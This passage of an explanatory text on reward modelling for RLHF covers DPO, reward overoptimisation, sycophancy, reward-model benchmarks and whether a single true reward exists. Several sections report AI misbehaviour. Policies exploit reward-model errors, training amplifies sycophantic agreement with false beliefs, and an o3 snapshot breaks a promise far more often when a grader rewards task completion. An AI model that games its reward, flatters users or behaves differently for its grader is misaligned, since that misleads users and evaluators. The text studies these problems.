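Computing $Z(x)$ would mean adding up every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ cancels in the difference. Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimisation (DPO) on this cancellation. They took the usual loss for fitting a reward model and put the policy in place of the reward:

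$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The implied reward gap is $0.5 \times \log 4$, or about 0.69, so the policy implicitly predicts that a labeller would prefer the chosen response 67% of the time.

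DPO needs no separate reward network and no sampling during training. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as effective as the standard method.

DPO still assumes that a hidden reward produces the comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that for any such reward, some policy represents it up to a constant for each prompt. Comparisons that no reward can fit, like those of the three summaries, therefore cause the same problem as before. A flexible enough policy trained by DPO would reach the same compromise as a reward model.

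### How a small error grows

Suppose a reward model scores all ordinary responses to a prompt at 0 but wrongly gives a 3 to one bad response, which the reference policy writes 1% of the time. With $\beta = 2$, the best policy multiplies the bad response's probability by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, and after rescaling writes it about 4% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is $e^{6}$, or about 400, and the policy writes the bad response about 80% of the time.

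Most reward models are also partly correct. Suppose the reference policy writes a good response 10% of the time, and the reward model correctly gives it a reward of 2. The bad response has a true reward of −3.

| $\beta$ | Good response | Bad response | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 1% | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 23% | 4% | 0.56 | 0.34 |
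| 1 | 40% | 11% | 1.14 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 39% | 2.22 | −0.11 |
| 0.25 | 15% | 84% | 2.84 | −2.22 |

As the penalty weakens, the learned reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises at first and then collapses. Training past the peak in true reward is called overoptimisation. The true reward rises at first because the good response is much more common than the bad one. It falls later because the extra point on the bad response begins to matter more than its rarity.

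A developer would see only the column for the learned reward.

### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

To plot the true column for a real system, people must judge the policy's responses again at every stage of training, which takes a great many judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

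They did this with reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-$n$ sampling. Best-of-$n$ leaves the policy unchanged, draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It also moves the output away from the reference policy, by $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, which is about 6 nats for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000.

With both methods the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fit the curves:

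$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The fitted coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ measures how fast quality improves at first and $b$ how fast the improvement wears off. For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$, quality peaks at 4 nats, and by 16 nats the policy is no better than it was at the start. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples and found that it still held with up to 60,000.

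Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimisation. More comparisons generally helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

The gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without the KL penalty. The penalty only made the policy stop sooner, so ending training at the right moment would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

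"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" offers two main explanations for the shape of its curves. The first is that if a proxy score equals quality plus independent random noise, the highest-scoring responses are partly the ones with lucky noise. When quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of the apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind shrinks the gain but can't make quality fall. The paper attributes the fall mostly to responses unlike any in the comparison data. If longer answers were always better in the data, for instance, a proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

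Fresh comparisons should help with the second problem, as they did for the Pong agent that had learned only to avoid losing. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score, though they did not test this.

The experiment measures the gap between a proxy and the model that labelled its data. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup leaves out a second gap found in real systems, between what labellers choose and what people intend. Reward models may also share mistakes. If the gold model made the same mistake as the proxy, its scores would rise where a person would judge the output to be worse.

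### What later work has added

DPO can also overoptimise, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with ones written by people to give the model a win rate. Win rates again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted them well. Where $\beta$ was low, the best model often appeared a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, overoptimised almost at once, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, overoptimised much less. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes the same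 pattern in standard RLHF, DPO and selection among finished responses.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ nats, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

In their model, the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the data contain no information about any others. The highest reward we can expect from a policy is therefore the largest of $2M$ draws, which grows only as the square root of $\log M$. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ and raises this maximum by about 40%. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, moving further from the reference policy adds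 risk without increasing the reward we can expect.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation. In real language, similar responses have similar rewards, so a good reward model can learn about responses that nobody compared. The close fit suggests that this generalization helps less than one might expect, at least for proxies of up to 4 billion parameters.

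*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as true quality plus an error, and proves that whether the KL penalty can limit the damage, even in principle, depends on how common extreme errors are. Suppose an error above $t$ has probability $1/t^2$ under the reference policy. A policy that produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of responses raises its average reward by about 20, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats from the reference policy. A policy that produces errors above a million in one of every 100,000 responses gains as much with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats. The average learned reward can thus grow without limit while the policy stays almost identical to the reference policy and its responses get no better.

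The penalty does work if errors are independent of true quality and extreme errors are much rarer, as with a normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models and found scores consistent with this safer case. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. But errors are probably not independent of quality, and the researchers conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked.

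In 2024 Fluri and colleagues proved that a small average error in the learned reward does not guarantee a good policy. In the example with ordinary responses and one bad one, the reward model is wrong by 3 points on 1% of responses, an average error of 0.03, and with $\beta = 2$ its best policy writes the bad response 4% of the time. A reward model that is wrong by 30 points on 0.1% of responses has the same average error, but its best policy at the same $\beta$ writes the bad response almost every time. A guarantee needs a limit on the largest error. If no score is off by more than 0.03, the policy that looks best is at most 0.06 worse than the one that is best, but nobody can check every possible response to confirm that limit.

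Some methods therefore avoid relying fully on high scores. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists several approaches, including adding an estimate of uncertainty to the score, retraining the reward model on its weaknesses and merging several reward models into one. Pessimism of this kind has theoretical support. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a deliberately pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data cover the right responses.

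### When labellers reward agreement

A reward model can also be right about what labellers prefer, unlike those discussed so far, and still train a sycophantic policy, one that agrees with a user's stated view even when that view is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces this behaviour from the labellers' comparisons to the finished policy.

Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if a response agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. From the exact solution under the KL penalty, they derive the change in how often the policy agrees:

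$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\;e^{\hat r/\beta}\big)$$

Training makes agreement more common exactly when the covariance is positive, that is, when agreeing responses have a higher average value of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ than other responses. Suppose the reference policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing response 1 point above every correction. With $\beta = 0.5$, the trained policy agrees 76% of the time. If corrections score 1 point higher instead, agreement falls to about 5%. The same formula applies to any measurable behaviour, such as length or flattery.

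The gap in scores comes from the labellers. If the Bradley-Terry model fits, the reward model scores agreement higher than correction on average when the average log-odds of agreement beating correction are positive. Agreement can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose it wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. Agreement still wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative because the strongly negative log-odds in the tenth pair outweigh the small positive log-odds in the other nine.

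Shapira and colleagues looked for such gaps in public reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer, and had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. For roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. Because the language model was told to agree or correct, its responses may differ from what it would write unprompted. The best-of-$n$ test partly addresses this, since it used ordinary responses and the measured gaps still predicted the direction of change.

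One proposed fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. In the example above, the right penalty is exactly 1 point, which returns agreement to 30%. Applying the penalty requires a detector that can tell agreement from tact and false beliefs from true ones, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too.

In 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then one of its main chatbot models, because the update had made the model sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI explained that post-training had put too much weight on short-term preference signals. This explanation fits the researchers' own account, but it doesn't show that the mechanism they describe was responsible.

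Whether sycophancy counts as an error depends on what "true reward" means. If it means the function that produced the labellers' comparisons, a reward model that favours agreement may be perfectly accurate, and more comparisons from the same people will only confirm that. Calling this a failure requires a standard other than the labellers' choices, such as the facts when the question is factual.

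### Learning what the grader wants

Sycophancy requires only that agreement scores well. A capable model may also learn about how its developers score it and act on that directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In ordinary training, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves like one that tries to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore had to create situations in which the two aims would lead to different behaviour.

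In one experiment, two copies of a model were fine-tuned on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. Both copies then face a coding task that they can complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A model that ignores the grader should break the promise less often when the grader rewards task completion, because in that version the leadership wants honesty.

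The models were snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. An earlier snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 24% when they described one that rewards honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A similar upward trend appeared, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, for harmless questions of style such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described a conflict between users and leadership, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little during training.

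The grader in these documents is an automated program for coding tasks, so the result provides little direct evidence about people comparing chatbot answers. The honesty result also comes from one task, and the fine-tuning had a side effect, since training on either set of documents made the early snapshot break promises much less often than before. Still, the late snapshot is a problem for anyone who evaluates a policy by its score, because it would do well under a grader that rewards honesty and behave quite differently under one that doesn't.

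### Tests that supply their own truth

One way to judge a method for estimating an unavailable reward is to test it on a task where the true reward is known. Researchers write down a reward, hide it from the learner, and have a program called a simulated labeller answer comparisons according to it. Christiano and colleagues did this with robots and Atari games. Experiments with gold models do the same, but with a neural network in place of a game score.

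Simulated labellers are cheap, and they let researchers change one thing at a time, such as the number of comparisons or the rate of mistakes. But they base their answers on a true reward, so experiments with them don't show whether people have one or make mistakes the way the program does.

A second kind of test compares the learned reward with the true one directly. Researchers have defined distances between reward functions that ignore harmless differences, such as scale and potential-based shaping, and some of these distances limit how much worse the best policy under one reward can be under the other. Computing them requires both functions. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) objects that the true reward can be unavailable in RLHF, since developers would not be learning a reward if they already had it. Such distances are useful for studying algorithms in simulation and for comparing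 two learned rewards, but a developer with only human comparisons cannot use them to measure the error in her estimate.

### Held-out comparisons

The cheapest test with real labellers is to keep some of their comparisons out of training and count how often the reward model agrees with those comparisons. This assumes that the labellers' choices are right, at least on average.

Even a perfect reward model would not agree with every label. If two responses differ by 1 point in reward and labellers choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, they pick the better response only 73% of the time. The highest accuracy to expect on such pairs is therefore 73%, and a higher score is probably due to chance.

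A bigger weakness, which misled the feeding robot's developers, is that optimisation can push a policy towards behaviour that is rare in both the training and test pairs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with text. A model writes two responses 49% of the time each and a third 2% of the time. The third is the least acceptable, but the reward model scores it highest, while ranking the other two correctly. If we draw pairs of different responses from this model, the reward model ranks about 92% of them correctly. The remaining 8% all contain the third response, which is the one a policy optimised against this reward model would learn to write.

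Accuracy also does not measure how easy a reward model is to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow if the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses that the policy is likely to write. A reward model can have this fault and still rank every pair correctly, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of the scores to the power of $-1/3$, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

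The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model that separates excellent essays from good ones may not help a policy that writes only poor ones, because it scores all of those about equally. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that a less accurate reward model could train a policy better than the true reward did, if its scores varied more. Kaufmann and colleagues also note that a good policy often does not require a perfectly accurate reward model. So a single accuracy figure, measured without reference to any policy, isn't enough to choose a reward model.

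### Reward model benchmarks

Benchmarks run the same kind of test on a fixed, public set of prompts. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), most of the 1,865 prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model has to give the good one the highest score. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and the best model in the original comparison scored 84%. The prompts test factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and obeying exact instructions. A sixth group contains prompts with several right answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether the reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

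Malik and colleagues deliberately avoided questions of taste in their benchmark because people's preferences are subjective. Its ground truth is therefore a set of answers that somebody can defend as correct, which a benchmark for creative writing lacks.

Developers want a benchmark to predict how good a policy will be after training. Malik and colleagues report that scores on their benchmark correlate strongly with results from best-of-$n$ sampling but are only a helpful signal for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the reward model also had to come from the same family of language models as the policy, or the results could get much worse. Choosing a reward model by its score alone is therefore risky.

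Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, checked this kind of prediction against real votes. They trained copies of one language model with different reward models and put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous chatbots. They then compared the votes with measures of the reward models. For the top reward models, scores on the first version of RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes, so choosing by the benchmark would have been worse than choosing at random. Frick and colleagues built their own benchmark from 16,038 human votes and questions with checkable answers. They also found overoptimisation without any training of the language model, because on one set of programming problems many reward models picked worse solutions when they had more candidates to choose from.

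Prediction seems harder still when the goal is to suit individual users. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares the ranking of reward models on three personalised benchmarks with the ranking of the policies they train. For policies trained with reinforcement learning, the rank correlation (where 1 means identical rankings) is only 0.37 for the paper's own benchmark, and 0.14 and 0.03 for the other two.

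### The trajectory alignment coefficient

Where a policy acts over many steps, a developer may want to check a reward before spending days training on it. The measure proposed in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, the trajectory alignment coefficient, needs only a person's choices between pairs of trajectories. The developer adds up the reward along each trajectory, notes which one the reward favours, and counts the agreements $P$ and disagreements $Q$:

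$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$X_0$ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number that tie only for the person. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. With 15 pairs, 12 agreements, 3 disagreements and no ties, the result is $9/15 = 0.6$.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing the coefficient helps people write rewards. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, trying to match an expert's choices between 15 pairs of videos. Everyone saw the return of each trajectory, and six people also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, against 20% for the other five ($p = 0.042$). With so few people and standard errors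 close to 20 percentage points, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The people who saw the coefficient also reported a workload about 30% lower.

This measure requires only an expert whose choices are worth matching, not a true reward function. Muslimani and colleagues also used a smooth version of the coefficient as a loss for training reward models, and it did at least as well as the usual loss on three simulated tasks. If a developer trains a reward model this way, a high coefficient on the training pairs is no longer independent evidence that the reward is good.

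### Fresh judgements of the trained policy

According to Frick and colleagues, the gold standard for testing a reward model is to train a policy on it and see how good the policy is. People then judge the responses that optimisation produced, including any that exploit the reward model. If the learned reward went up but people like the new responses less, the developer has found overoptimisation. She doesn't need a reward function or even consistent preferences, only enough people to compare the new policy with the old one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends adding adversarial prompts and safety tests, because a sample of ordinary prompts may never trigger a rare failure.

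The test is expensive because every reward model needs its own training run and its own round of votes. A bad result is also slow to diagnose, since it could come from the reward model, the weight of the penalty or the training algorithm.

Testing a policy by human votes mainly assumes that the judges can see what matters. If people liked agreement when they labelled the training data, new people will probably like it when they vote on the result, and a sycophantic policy will win. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone who holds a mistaken belief tends to prefer answers that share it. They have not tested this, but it would apply to the votes that Frick and colleagues collected on Chatbot Arena, where users judge the answers to their own questions.

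Fresh judgements are more informative if the judges have something the labellers lacked, such as more time, a reference book or a record of what the system did. Checking a factual answer against a source can reveal that the more agreeable response was false. A poem can't be checked against a source, so a second reader's disagreement doesn't show that the first reader was wrong.

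## What must hold for a single true reward to exist

If two people disagree about which response is better, one of them may be wrong about the true reward, or there may be no single true reward. To find out which, we need to know whose preferences the true reward would represent and whether numbers can represent those preferences.

### Four meanings of "true reward"

Researchers use "true reward" for at least four things: one labeller's hidden utility, the designer's intention, an average over a population, and what people would judge after reflection. These can rank the same two responses differently. Suppose a user writes that she resigned yesterday to open a bakery, and asks what the assistant thinks. Response A congratulates her and offers a plan for the first month. Response B warns her that new bakeries often fail and advises her to keep her job.

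The labeller likes the warmth of A and picks it. The designer wants an assistant that is frank about risks, so B is closer to her intention. Across the population, 70% prefer A by 1 point and 30% prefer B by 4 points, so B scores 0.5 points higher on average even though most people prefer A. After reflection, people might notice that the warning is useless because the user has already resigned, and agree on A.

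Averaging rewards across a population also requires one point of reward to mean the same thing for everyone. Comparisons can't establish that, because they measure each person's rewards only relative to the size of that person's errors.

Even one person's preference can be ambiguous. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "welfare preferences", which concern only a person's own good, from "all-things-considered preferences", which include moral and social concerns. In the paper's example, most users say they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted short stories, but the developer still doesn't know whether those users think such a model would be right.

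Reflection may not identify a single true reward either. If people only learn more facts, we can treat their later preferences as better informed. But as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, people also change their values, for example when they take up a new way of life or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment. The later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones, and it is unclear which a system should follow.

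### One number per outcome

Whichever meaning we choose, a reward can represent preferences only if they have a certain structure. Much of reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004. It holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out five conditions that preferences must meet for this to be true. Their result covers both an agent with its own goals and RLHF, where one party has the preferences and another learns.

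Two of the conditions, completeness and transitivity, are enough for a ranking. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she considers A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she also considers A at least as good as C. If the set of outcomes is finite, we can then score each outcome by counting the outcomes it is at least as good as.

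Completeness rules out being unable to compare two options, which differs from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and a banana should choose whichever comes with an extra penny. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who may be unable to compare staying in a democracy where she risks severe poverty with moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Adding a penny to either option won't settle her choice.

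Labelling software can hide this difference. Christiano and colleagues let people answer "can't tell" as well as "tie", but an interface with only two buttons records a preference even when the labeller has none.

The usual argument for transitive preferences is that someone with circular ones can lose money. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a penny to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A, leaving her with A again and three pennies poorer. The corresponding argument for completeness is weaker. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite recent work showing that someone with incomplete preferences can avoid such losses by never accepting an option worse than one she turned down earlier.

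### Averages need more than a ranking

Reinforcement learning compares policies by their average reward, so the numbers assigned as rewards have to rank gambles correctly as well as outcomes. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that suitable numbers exist exactly when preferences between gambles are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions.

Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never changes which is better. In Bowling and colleagues' example, if you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. This must hold however the coins are weighted, as long as both have the same weighting.

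Continuity means that there is always a break-even point. Suppose you like apples best, bananas second and chocolate least. Then you must be indifferent between a banana for sure and a gamble that gives you an apple with some probability and chocolate otherwise. That probability measures the banana's utility to you. If we give an apple a value of 1 and chocolate 0, and you are indifferent at 80%, a banana is worth 0.8. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, but once we fix those two values, your preferences determine the rest.

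Reasonable goals can break these conditions. Bowling and colleagues show that independence can fail when a designer wants to maximise one thing subject to a limit on another. Suppose a taxi should be as fast as possible with at most a 1% risk of a collision. Route A takes 30 minutes with a 1% risk, and route B takes 20 minutes with a 2% risk, so the designer prefers A. Route C takes 40 minutes with no risk. Tossing a coin between A and C gives an average of 35 minutes and a 0.5% risk. Tossing a coin between B and C gives 30 minutes and a 1% risk, so the designer prefers this second mix because it is faster and still within the limit. Mixing in C has reversed the preference between A and B, so this goal can't be represented by giving each outcome a reward and comparing averages.

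People's choices can also violate independence. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain \$1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. In each choice, both options share an 89% chance of the same outcome, which is \$1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. The two choices are otherwise identical. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) concludes that a designer who writes a reward should know which goals these conditions exclude and be open to other ways of describing a goal.

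### Rewards for single steps

For an agent that acts over many steps, researchers usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step and not on what came before. Bowling and colleagues prove that this takes exactly one more condition. Let $u$ be the utility of a course of events, let $A$ and $B$ be two possible continuations, and let $t \cdot A$ mean the step $t$ followed by $A$. The condition is that

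$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

for some discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. Putting the same step in front of two continuations may shrink the difference between them, but by the same factor for every pair, and it can never reverse the preference. If all five conditions hold, utility builds up one step at a time:

$$u(t \cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

Promises violate this condition. You may prefer to stay home on Saturday rather than help a friend move, but prefer to help if you promised on Monday that you would. The promise reverses the preference, and no $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 can do that. If only the other four conditions hold, we can still define the reward for a step as the change in utility it brings, but this reward may depend on everything that happened earlier.

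*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of tasks that no Markov reward expresses. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. The agent may move in any of the four directions, as long as it keeps to that one.

A smaller case of theirs shows why this fails. Suppose an agent visits two rooms in turn, whatever it does, and pulls lever 1 or lever 2 in each. The task is to pull different levers in the two rooms. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be what the levers contribute to the return in one room, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ what they contribute in the other. Then

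$$(a_1 + b_2) + (a_2 + b_1) = (a_1 + b_1) + (a_2 + b_2)$$

The left side adds the returns of the two acceptable policies, and the right side adds those of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earn the highest possible return, both unacceptable ones must earn it too.

To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, there were some sets for which no Markov reward could make all the policies in the set optimal and no others. These failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. But random sets of policies are probably not much like tasks that anyone would want done, so the exact rates mean little for practice.

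The usual remedy is to add information to the state. If the state includes the last lever pulled, a reward for switching levers expresses the task. A chatbot that receives one score for a complete response avoids the problem because the reward model's input is the whole text, but the other four conditions must still hold.

Bowling and colleagues respond to the objection that psychologists have found people to be irrational. They argue that having a goal is different from pursuing it rationally, and that their theorem presumes that goals can be expressed rationally. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it helps less in RLHF, where the labellers' behaviour is the evidence about the goal. If their choices violate the theorem's conditions, a developer has to decide which choices to disregard.

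### A cycle that no reward fits

The three summaries discussed earlier had inconsistent gaps but a clear order. Dong and colleagues give an example that has no clear order either, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two comparisons out of three.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even if every labeller is consistent. Suppose one labeller ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in the 18th century.

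Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that wins two times in three has a reward $\log 2$, or about 0.69, higher than the other response's. As with the three summaries, the gaps around the loop would have to sum to zero, but the comparisons imply a sum of $3 \log 2$, or about 2.08, so no reward function fits them.

The best available compromise is to score all three responses equally. If $\Delta$ is the reward gap in favour of the usual winner, the average loss on a pair is

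$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{3}\log\sigma(-\Delta) = \log(1+e^{-\Delta}) + \tfrac{\Delta}{3}$$

When we add this up around the loop, the last terms cancel because the gaps sum to zero. This leaves a sum of three identical convex functions, which is lowest when the gaps are equal. Equal gaps that sum to zero must all be zero, so the reward model predicts 50% for every pair instead of 67%. Its loss is 0.693 per comparison, against 0.637 for a predictor that knows the true frequencies.

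Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward can match the majority's choice on every pair exactly when the majority's preferences contain no cycles. They also prove that if at least three labellers rank the responses at random according to a standard probability model, cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows.

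In the simplest case, where all rankings are equally likely, three labellers who rank three responses produce a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%. But 150 responses can be split into 50 separate groups of three, and the chance that at least one group forms a cycle is $1 - (17/18)^{50}$, or about 94%.

Real labellers agree much more than this, since nearly all of them would rank a clear answer above gibberish. The full theorem allows some responses to be more popular than others, but it still relies on a model of how people rank rather than data from labellers. It also concerns only whether any cycle exists. One cycle among three nearly equal responses rules out a perfect reward, but it may do almost no harm to a policy trained on an imperfect one.

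### Two kinds of misfit

A reward model can misfit the comparisons because its representation $\phi$ is too coarse, or because no set of scores would fit them. Dong and colleagues separate the two. Let $\bar p$ be the frequency with which one response beats another when all labellers are pooled, and let $\tilde p_\phi$ be the average of these frequencies over all pairs that look the same under $\phi$. If $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss of a predictor that knows every $\bar p$, then

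$$\mathcal{L}(r) - \mathcal{L}^* = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p_\phi)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p_\phi \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward between the two responses. They call the first term on the right the embedding loss and the second the agreement cost.

In the example with the cycle, suppose $\phi$ doesn't distinguish A from C. A beats B two times in three and C beats B one time in three, so the merged response beats B half the time. Equal scores fit this exactly, so the agreement cost is zero and the whole excess of 0.057 is embedding loss. If $\phi$ distinguishes all three responses, the embedding loss is zero, but the agreement cost is 0.057 because no scores fit the cycle exactly.

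Dong and colleagues prove that as the representation becomes richer, a measure of the information it loses never increases, while a lower bound on the agreement cost never decreases. In their experiments, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as they used more dimensions.

A richer representation can always reproduce the scores of a coarser one, so adding detail can't raise the lowest achievable total error. In the example, that minimum stays at 0.057. The total error in the earlier experiments was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, and its rise beyond that level presumably comes from how the researchers fitted the scores. The split also implies that better representations eventually stop helping, because once $\phi$ distinguishes every response, all the remaining error comes from fitting one score to these comparisons.

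The experiments with jokes and sushi also don't test whether individuals have circular preferences. The researchers derived the comparisons from each person's ratings or rankings, which always have an order, so any conflict there comes from pooling people with different tastes.

### Evidence from people's choices

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered individuals a series of gambles, each with a slightly smaller prize and a slightly better chance of winning than the last. Some participants chose the larger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles but the better odds when they compared the two ends of the series, so their choices formed a cycle. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued in 2011 that much of the evidence for such cycles also fits people whose preferences are transitive at any moment but vary from one moment to the next.

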